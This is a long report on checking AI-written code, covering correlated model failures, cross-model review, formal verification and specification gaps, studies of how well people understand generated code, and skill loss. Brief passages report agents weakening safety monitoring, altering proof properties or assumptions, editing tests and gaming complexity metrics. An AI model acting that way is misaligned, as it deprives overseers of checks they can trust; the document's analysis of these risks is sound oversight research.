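If a reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, its approval adds little. The best evidence comes from a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 human programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. They were testing the idea that running several versions and taking the majority answer would correct the mistakes in any one version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

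*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Agents using models from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs in three languages, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

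Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, those programs wrongly reject the points.

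A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against mistakes that only one program made, but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 12 mostly older models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. This fell to 24% when all five came from the same model.

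While these experiments tested models as writers, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested them as reviewers. It used 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On code, though, Claude's reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

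Song's experiment is small, and according to its records, Claude planted the errors, so they are not necessarily the mistakes it makes without noticing. A model might easily spot a planted error and still overlook its own misunderstanding of a request.

Similar models share many mistakes, and using a different company's model to review the work helps somewhat. It helps least when the request is unclear, because every model has to guess what the request means. Ayende similarly objects that even when one agent reviews another, somebody still has to state unambiguously what the system should do.

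### Design rules and live monitoring

A reviewer who keeps writing the same comment can turn it into an automatic check. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) quotes an essay that describes the reviewer's real job as making each class of comment unnecessary. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) describes using Claude to study how a team's strongest reviewers worked, with the aim of creating a gate that every change must pass before a person spends time on it.

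OpenAI's team enforced its rules about dependencies between layers this way. Such a check applies its rule consistently to every change, so its errors come mainly from the rule itself. For example, a payroll team might forbid the pension code from calling the loan code. The check would catch a direct call but could miss a case where both depend on the same stored figure. Agents can also satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose, as when they lowered complexity scores by splitting functions. There is little evidence of how many faults design rules prevent, because the teams that praise them have seldom tried working without them.

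Monitoring is a way to catch faults that get through to users. A company first releases a change to a small share of users, watches for errors and complaints, and restores the old version if something goes wrong. Unlike tests, this can catch faults that nobody imagined, but a small trial can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a payroll provider tries a new version on 1,000 of its 100,000 employees, and a fault underpays one person in 5,000. The chance that the trial underpays nobody is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. The full release would then underpay about 20 people. Even if the trial does underpay someone, an error of a few dollars produces no error message, so the employee has to notice it.

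Meta's records give some idea of how often faults escape. Its RADAR system sorts proposed changes by risk and accepts low-risk ones after automatic checks and an AI review. By May 2026 it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that engineers reversed the accepted changes a third as often as other changes, and that the accepted changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often.

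Those ratios suggest that Meta can identify a large set of changes that rarely cause incidents, which is useful if reviewers' time is scarce. They don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because RADAR deliberately takes the safest changes. A system that picked out the safe changes and checked nothing might report similar ratios.

### Proofs about real software

Formal verification can rule out a fault for every possible input. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, rejects invalid proofs, so people don't have to read a proof or trust its author.

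CompCert's developers worked this way, but few others did. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that people had to write the proofs by hand. Its own method is to give whole proof tasks to Claude Code, an agent built for ordinary programming. AI systems have now produced several proofs about real software:

- Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. As de Moura (2026) describes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean then checked a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.
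- Agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems for three existing codebases, according to Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*. The work exposed real bugs in a drone autopilot.
- Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, asked agents to write both code and proofs for 43 small systems modelled on real ones. The best agent proved every required property for 27.
- Agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) made programs faster and proved them equivalent to the old versions. The existing program served as the specification, which works only when a change is supposed to leave behaviour alone.

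A proof that a program is correct doesn't cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a verified version of zlib 105 million times on inputs chosen to break it. The tests found no memory errors in the proved code. They did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one of which was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

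### The sorting routine that returns nothing

A larger gap lies between the specification and what people want. Suppose a payroll program has to sort its employees' weekly hours, 45, 38 and 42, from lowest to highest. Somebody writes this specification for an output of *k* numbers:

output₁ ≤ output₂ ≤ … ≤ output*ₖ*.

If a specification requires only that a routine return numbers in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. So does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. A proof assistant will accept a valid proof that either routine meets the specification.

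The missing clause is that the output must contain every value exactly as many times as the input does. The count matters because if two employees worked 40 hours and one worked 38, the list 38, 40 contains every value in the input but leaves out one employee's hours. With both clauses, the only acceptable answer for the first three employees is 38, 42, 45.

The theorem about zlib has a similar gap. It doesn't show that the program saves any space, because a program that left every file at its original size could also return the original after decompression. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, a chart cut off part of a histogram. Their specification requires the chart's limits to contain every point and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could set the limits so wide that the histogram would be tiny.

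Agents often leave such gaps. When Ma and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write its own specifications, only 56% passed their audit. The rest usually covered only part of the required behaviour. With its own specifications, the agent resolved no more issues than it did without any. With correct ones, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. Some of that rise may have come from details missing from the original issue, but that also suggests the agent's main problem was knowing exactly what people wanted.

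People make these mistakes too. Ye and colleagues had reviewed all of their specifications by hand, but they found several more errors when they let agents submit proofs that a specification was wrong.

A proof moves the need for human understanding from the code to the specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, staff at the cryptography company Succinct checked what each theorem claimed and left the proofs to the computer. They found this much easier than checking the arguments by hand, although a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean. Whoever reads those lines has to know what the system is for and notice any requirements missing from the specification.

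### Osmani and Ewerlöf on who needs to understand

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who helps build an AI coding tool, used to advise programmers to review every line of generated code. By June 2026 he was arguing in *Agentic Code Review* that the depth of review should depend on the stakes, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. In September he wrote that "you don't need to read all the code". He still wants every change to get some review, which an agent may do, and he wants a person to own the decision to release it.

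Osmani thinks how quickly a team can stop reading code depends on the cost of checking unread work and the cost of undoing failures that the checks miss. A rough calculation shows how much the cost of a failure matters. Suppose 9% of the changes that pass an AI reviewer are still wrong, and a careful reader would catch half of those. Reading one change then prevents 0.045 faults on average. If a fault costs $200, reading a change saves an average of $9, which doesn't justify $50 of an engineer's time, but if a fault costs $200,000, the average saving is $9,000.

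The calculation requires somebody to know how much harm a fault could do, which depends on what the change can affect. An engineer who doesn't know that the tax report uses the pension rate will underestimate the risk of changing that rate. People therefore still need to understand how the parts of the system are connected when review is matched to risk, though they don't need to understand every line. A model can estimate risk, as Meta's does, but it learns from past incidents and may misjudge the risk of a new kind of incident.

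*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026), published two days before Osmani's essay, argues for the opposite emphasis. Ewerlöf, also an engineer, writes that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand", and that AI can never be accountable because nobody can punish it. He names four kinds of software that don't strictly require reading the code: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results people can check, and AI weapons, whose makers direct the risk at other people. He thinks most software that companies pay engineers to write, such as medical and financial systems, can tolerate little risk.

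The two men agree more than their headlines suggest. Ewerlöf, too, says that the time spent understanding code should depend on risk tolerance, which rises when a company can notice a failure quickly and contain it. They differ mainly on whether anything other than reading the code can give a person enough understanding to take responsibility for a decision.

Taken literally, Ewerlöf's principle is too strong. An employer is responsible for its payroll even if it bought the payroll program and can't read the code. But it can demand an explanation from the supplier, whose engineers presumably understand the product. If an agent wrote the program and nobody at the supplier understands it, the employer can ask only the agent. Responsibility seems to require that somebody in the supply chain can explain what went wrong and prevent it from happening again, though it may not require each person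 to understand the code.

### What would perfect coding skill leave for people?

Even if agents never made a programming mistake, somebody would still have to decide what they should build. *Fragments* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, quotes an engineer who spent five and a half years on a council that reviewed interfaces at Firebase, Google's app-building platform. The council's most valuable feedback was more often that a proposal contradicted customers' understanding of the product from the last release, and never about a bug. A perfect agent might notice the contradiction too, but it couldn't settle whether the company should confuse its customers or give up the feature.

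This kind of decision requires understanding what the system does and how its parts appear to users, which is much less than understanding every line of code. Viktor Farcic, a host of DevOps Paradox, already spends most of his review time on interfaces. He says he understands more code than ever but a smaller percentage of his systems, because he now builds several features a day.

Legal and professional responsibility would also remain. Better agents would cause fewer accidents, but courts, regulators and customers would still want a person or a company to answer for those that happened. Companies could meet that demand on paper by having an engineer approve changes she doesn't understand, which would give them someone to blame without making the software safer. Osmani mentions a widely read post by someone two weeks into a new job who spent their days pressing enter on code that nobody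 read.

Even a perfectly skilled programming agent might not do what people want. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Greater skill could make this problem worse, since a better programmer can hide unwanted behaviour in code that looks harmless.

Reading every line would be a poor defence against an agent that programs much better than its reader, so people would need checks that the agent can't influence. Tests help less if the agent can edit them, and a second model checking the code may share the agent's aims and blind spots. A proof assistant is harder to fool, but Ye and colleagues still had to stop agents from altering the required properties or adding convenient assumptions to their proofs. A company that relies on proofs therefore needs someone who understands the specification, can tell whether the agent has changed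 it, and knows what it leaves out, because an untrustworthy agent could do anything the specification doesn't cover without invalidating the proof.

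## How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

A person who checks an agent's work can stop a bad change only if she understands the code well enough to recognise that the change is bad. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how well people understood particular code after working with AI. Most participants were students, and the programs were small. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment looked at learning new skills instead.

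### Three kinds of debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Margaret-Anne Storey, 2026) distinguishes technical debt, which is in the code, from two newer problems. Cognitive debt builds up in people when a team loses its shared understanding of a system faster than the team renews it. Intent debt arises when the team's documents don't record the goals, limits and reasons that should guide later changes.

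A payroll program could have all three kinds of debt. Six copies of the overtime rate are technical debt. If nobody on the team remembers that the loan calculation uses the pension rate, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody documented that the bank wanted the cut-off on the 30th, the program has intent debt. An agent could merge the six copies in an afternoon without fixing the other two problems. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt in this way while cognitive and intent debt grow.

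Storey is concerned with whether a team's members together know enough to change the system safely. In her example, a student team in an entrepreneurship course had been adding features quickly. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

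The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Storey acknowledges that the code may also have been messy, and student projects can stall like this without AI.

### Finding planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the loss directly. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers look for faults in three pieces of Java code. The experiment used a crossover design, meaning that each person worked under every condition, so differences in general ability largely cancelled out. It had four steps:

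1. Each participant solved one programming task by hand and another with an AI chat. For a third task, she only read the description.
2. The researchers tested her two solutions and sent back any that failed.
3. They planted four faults in each of her solutions, and five in a solution to the third task that she had never seen.
4. She searched all three for faults, without AI or any other help.

Participants didn't know they would have to find faults, so they had no special reason to study the code. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. The three tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice. A typical fault changed a number by one, such as starting overtime after 41 hours instead of 40.

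| | Own code | Code from the AI chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

In unadjusted averages, people were 20% faster with their own code than with generated code and found 11% more faults in it (8.5 percentage points). The significance test used time per fault (third row), which combines speed and success and is adjusted for the task, its place in the session and participants' experience. Time per fault was 22% lower for people's own code than for generated code (*p* = 0.043), and 52% lower for generated code than for unseen code (*p* < 0.001). Both results meet the usual standard of *p* < 0.05, though the first only narrowly.

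By this measure, people understood code from the chat almost as well as their own and far better than a stranger's. The comparison with a stranger's code is rough, because that code had an extra fault and participants had never tried to solve the problem it addressed. At a company where agents write thousands of lines that nobody reads, engineers' understanding is probably closer to the result for a stranger's code than to the result for code from the chat.

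Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for generated code. They searched for the faults in the same session, so the gap might be smaller a month later, when memories have faded.

The chat also saved about ten minutes of programming time, cutting the average from nearly 25 minutes to 14 and a half. Searching generated code for faults took only 30 seconds longer, so someone would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But people overlooked an average of 0.8 of the four faults in generated code, compared with 0.46 in their own. In a payroll program, one extra missed fault could easily take up more than the ten minutes saved.

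The tasks were tiny, each requiring a single Java function. The chat ran on Qwen3-32B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the description of the grading task, the model failed on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would leave participants less to do, and they might learn less. But Oertel and colleagues also mention that its code might be easier to follow because it would be closer to what developers expect.

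### Agents, chatbots and existing code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it, and extended the game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button.

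The agent's users built more complete games in less time than the chatbot's users, but understood them much less well. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Both groups extended their games about equally well, but the agent's users had started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse at extending their games.

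The agent's users were worse at recognising their own code and at explaining what a piece of it was for, but about as good at predicting what would happen if a given line changed. That may be because they could still see how the game behaved, though Balepur and colleagues suspect that the prediction questions were too easy. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares two ways of using AI but doesn't measure the effect of AI itself.

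Two smaller studies found no clear loss of understanding overall. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on comprehension without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59).

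With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. The order of the conditions makes a loss more plausible. Everyone had worked in the same codebase for up to half an hour before using Copilot, which should have raised their scores, although tiredness may have lowered them.

The other study is *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). According to Oertel and colleagues, it had 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension, on average, between working with AI and without it. But developers who let the AI steer them performed well only while they had access to it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

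Both clear losses of understanding involved code that participants would otherwise have written themselves. In Qiao and colleagues' study, other people had written most of the code whether or not participants used AI, and participants got only about half the marks even without it. This fits Storey's explanation that people form at least a partial understanding of code while they write it, so AI reduces their understanding most when it does the writing for them. But four small studies with different tests can't establish that, and none used a model close to the best of late 2026.

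### Do people notice what they don't understand?

Storey warns about "cognitive surrender", a term from the researchers Shaw and Nave for accepting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. She contrasts it with delegating a well-defined job, such as checking spelling. Surrender was associated with weaker understanding in these experiments. Balepur and colleagues found that the six students who auto-accepted the agent's edits scored 62% on comprehension, while the seven who accepted changes file by file scored 78%. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the half of participants with better comprehension went back to look at code after writing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 for the rest.

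These patterns may partly reflect ability. Students who reviewed each file had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, and someone who already understands code may find it more rewarding to inspect. Even these students scored below the chatbot group's average, so reviewing code didn't fully substitute for writing it.

Storey also thinks cognitive debt is dangerous because a team doesn't see it building up. The experiments support this only in part. In the Rostock study, people who rated their understanding of their code higher did find faults faster, and Balepur and colleagues found a similar link. So people have some idea of how well they understand a program, but the same link could appear if they all overrated their understanding by the same amount. Of 33 participants in Rostock, 27 rated their understanding of the generated code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 18 saw no difference between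 the generated code and their own. Ten admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said they were done once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

Knowing that they understand less may not change how people use AI. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. One asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build it.

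### What teams do about it

Professional developers make the same choice under deadline pressure. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had begun to give up reading them. Others knowingly accepted code they didn't understand because it worked and they had to keep moving, and one of them compared it to a landmine that might eventually explode.

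When AI-written code fails, some developers describe the bug to an agent, ask it to find and fix the cause, and rerun the tests. This keeps the system running, but nobody understands it any better afterwards, and the next repair depends on an agent too. In the survey, 53.9% rated this approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices studied. Doubts about it seem reasonable, since agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment often failed to repair what they had broken, even when told that something was wrong. A developer who can tell the agent what went wrong should get better results, but she needs to understand some of the code to do that.

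A more popular idea, at 67.1%, was to keep the specifications, tests and tools needed to regenerate the software, and to treat the code as replaceable. People would then have less need to understand the code, provided the specifications and tests were complete. The respondents rated how effective they thought these practices were, and they all build agents, so they may be unusually willing to trust agents.

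*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects more cautious advice from 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners. Many recommend a "comprehension gate", a rule that nobody may merge code until somebody can explain it. One describes an agent that quizzes the developer about a change and blocks it until she answers properly. Others suggest limiting each change to what a person can review in one sitting, or having colleagues walk one another through code they didn't write. These rules would slow agents down considerably. For OpenAI's team, whose agents wrote far more code than its engineers could read, a gate on every change would have removed much of the reason for using agents.

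The review shows what practitioners propose, but not how common the practices are or whether they work. Its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it mostly found people who already saw a problem and probably missed engineers who are happy not to understand their code.

### Does a map of the system help?

Better tools might restore some understanding without slowing the agent. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows a software project as a diagram beside the chat. Each box is something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and labelled arrows show how the boxes affect one another. A model draws the diagram and updates it when the agent changes the code. In a payroll program, an engineer might see an arrow from the pension rate to the tax report and learn that one affects the other.

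The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with the diagram or with the chat alone. Each had an agent make three successive changes to a copy of Python-Markdown, a text-formatting library, and then took a comprehension test. The median main score was 6.0 out of 16 points with the diagram and 5.5 without it, which is little evidence that the diagram helped.

The diagram may have changed what people learned. Its users scored higher on questions about how parts of the program relate (a median of 7.5 out of 18, against 4.0) and lower on finding the exact place in the code (0.5 out of 5, against 2.0). If these differences are real, the trade-off is right for someone who supervises agents, who can leave finding the line to an agent but needs to know what else a change might affect. However, the uncertainty ranges for both differences include zero, and a model marked the answers with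 no person checking its marks.

People who used the diagram also kept up their pace on the later tasks, while the others slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes. This is the strongest result in the tool's favour, but it is one of many exploratory comparisons.

Both groups scored low, which is more striking than the difference between them. Every participant passed every acceptance test on all three tasks, yet a typical participant got little more than a third of the marks for understanding the features they had just built. They could look at the project during the comprehension test but could not ask the agent about it. All eight people who had the diagram said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. Once the tests have passed, people have little reason to look at the information a tool shows them.

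### Could people just ask the agent?

In the Rostock experiment and the Vibe-GUIDE study, participants could not ask an AI for help during the comprehension test. Some engineers would say such a test measures the wrong thing. Storey reports that some practitioners see no need to record how a system came to be the way it is, because a team can reconstruct what it needs later. If an agent can explain any part of a system in a minute, a team might not need to remember how that part works. The explanation can also be more current than a person's memory. An agent reading the latest code might have led the engineer in Ginac's story directly to the cause of the duplicate charges.

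People can't ask about a dependency they have never heard of, but a good agent could list everything a change affects without being asked. The problem is therefore more a weakness of tools that only answer questions than of explanations in general.

Intent debt is a harder problem, because an agent asked for a reason that nobody recorded may make one up. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review says a confident invented reason is worse than admitting ignorance. Storey worries that when agents write documentation, a team can have a complete set of explanations that nobody has thought about, which makes its cognitive debt harder to notice.

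There is little direct evidence about whether AI explanations help people understand code. Ten of the 15 participants in Qiao and colleagues' study said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase, though most had used it to write code and had not asked for explanations. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on comprehension, slightly less than those who pasted in the task description. The six had done at least as well as the others on the earlier quiz, so lack of background knowledge doesn't obviously explain the result. But six people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may have asked because they were already confused.

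A proper test would vary two things separately: whether people already know a system, and whether they can ask an agent about it. Suppose engineers have to decide which of an agent's proposed changes to a payroll program are safe. These invented figures show the share of harmful changes they might catch:

| | No agent to ask | Agent to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who have worked on the system for a year | 80% | 90% |
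| Engineers new to the system | 40% | 85% |

Here a year's experience adds 40 percentage points without the agent but only 5 with it, so the agent's explanations would have replaced most of the need for lasting knowledge. If the experienced engineers still led by 40 points when everyone could ask the agent, its explanations would be useful but would not replace that knowledge.

The system would have to be too large for anyone to learn during the experiment. The study would also need many more than 16 people, because it takes more data to show that an advantage has almost disappeared than to show that one exists. Some of the agent's explanations should be wrong or incomplete. A newcomer with a correct explanation may do as well as a veteran, but if the explanation leaves out the tax report, perhaps only the veteran would notice.

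## What is lost if low-level expertise disappears?

An engineer who asks an agent how the payroll program works may not need years of experience with that program, but she does need enough skill to notice when the explanation is wrong. This general skill is different from knowledge of one system. Ana's knowledge of the tax rules in her company's payroll code would be of little use at another company, but an engineer who can trace a wrong payslip through the source code, and if necessary through the compiler's output, can do the same anywhere, although more slowly in an unfamiliar system. If people stop learning to trace faults, every company will therefore have a problem, not just the one that loses Ana.

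### Why a few assembly experts were enough

The ability to think about machine code has already become rare among programmers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *LLMs as Compilers* says that the only people who can do it today work on compilers, runtimes, chips or exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security holes. The list should also include developers of kernels, the cores of operating systems. They still write some assembly because C can't express certain jobs, such as saving one program's registers so that another program can use the processor. Security researchers read machine code because people who write malicious software don't release the source code.

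A few experts are enough because each repair to a compiler such as GCC benefits everyone who uses it. Users also send their bug reports to the same few engineers, which keeps those engineers in practice. An instruction means the same thing in every program for a given type of processor, so an expert can easily move from working on a game to working on a bank's server. Other programmers rarely need an expert's help, because they can read the source code to learn what their programs do.

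Source code is harder to leave to a few experts. An expert who repairs a payroll program helps only the company that owns it. She would first have to learn that company's rules, and the company might not let an outsider see its code.

Low-level experts would also be harder to replace. Most people who read assembly started as ordinary programmers, and some began reading it when a program crashed for reasons the source code didn't explain. If agents write all the source code, there will be few ordinary programmers to recruit from. Future compiler writers and security researchers would need another way to learn, and something to practise on.

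### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. Operators therefore have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. This takes more skill than normal running, but they no longer get the daily practice that would build that skill.

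Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for years may perform like a beginner. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator changes the output of an industrial process smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Knowledge of how the process behaves also develops only through use and feedback, and people forget most of what they learn in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

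Better automation gives engineers less practice at repairing faults. Suppose a software team has 200 faults a year and agents repair 99% of them, which leaves two for the team's engineer. If the agents improve to 99.9%, she gets one every five years, and it is one that a very capable agent couldn't repair. Pooling the hard faults from many teams would help, as it does with compilers. At the 99.9% rate, ten thousand such teams would have 2,000 hard faults a year between them, enough to give 40 specialists 50 each.

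Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, the operator also can't check each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. A programmer who doesn't understand the code won't get far without AI, but she can keep going with an agent.

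Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulators. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be there at night to stop the operators switching it to manual. Practice should be cheaper in software than in a chemical plant, since a company can copy its payroll program, put an old fault back and ask engineers to find it without AI. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge thought training should teach general strategies. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, which will be hard to justify to a manager who hasn't seen a failure in years.

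Her argument applies less well to software when repairs can wait. She was mostly concerned with operators who had seconds or minutes to act, and she concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A payroll team can often restore yesterday's version and spend a week finding the fault. The team may not have that much time during a cyberattack, or when the fault has already corrupted the stored records.

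### Learning a library with and without AI

The later generations Bainbridge describes must first acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning in an experiment with 52 mostly junior developers. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

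The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, people without AI ran into more errors and probably got better at debugging by solving them.

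Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
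| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people in the last row learned about as much as those without AI and took slightly less time. The people in the third row asked more questions than those who delegated, but they learned the least and took the longest because they wanted the problem solved rather than explained. However, these groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own methods, those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who asked the agent to explain their project showed no such advantage.

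Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when AI does the work, but objects to drawing broader conclusions from the study he discusses. He notes that the study's AI assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old. Half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. He adds that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by completing more tasks.

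The AI group scored about three quarters as much as the others on the quiz, which roughly suggests that its members would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much. Saving two minutes on a 25-minute task allows only 9% more. The people who didn't retype saved almost enough time to make up the difference, and a modern agent could easily save much more. But this assumes that engineers learn something new from each task. If they learn nothing from the tasks they hand over, handing over more won't help.

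### Do programmers lose their skills over the years?

A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show whether professionals lose their skills. The direct test would follow working programmers for years and periodically measure what they can do without AI, but nobody appears to have published such a study. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) comes closer than most because it followed professional engineers over time, but it measured how they felt about their work and productivity, not their unaided skill.

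The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger signs improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining 18 fewer rating points, about 6% of the average gain. The association was close to zero among people who joined before AI tools were available and strongest among those who joined afterwards, which makes it less likely that the signs merely identify people who would improve slowly anyway.

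Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among the newest of these users, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with teams solving slightly more contest problems, about 0.16 more against an average of 4.8. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better. But elite users dropped out of the sample more often, and they too showed a slowdown when Yao loosened the rules for including people. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, so these results are weak evidence about people's ability to find a fault in a large system.

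The most cited evidence of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this evidence: the study included only 19 doctors, the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly.

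Some evidence suggests that people can still work well after losing access to AI. Yao's review reports that call-centre workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they first used it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment on GitHub in which less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT. They could therefore still manage without it, but the experiment took place long before agents wrote whole programs.

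### Where would new experts come from?

If experienced engineers keep their skills, the shortage will appear when they retire. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports payroll data analysed by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. AI is a plausible cause, because employment also fell in other occupations where AI can do much of the work. But the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 may also have contributed, and the data end before agents wrote most of the code at some companies. The data also cover young developers in general, so they don't show whether fewer people are entering compiler or security work.

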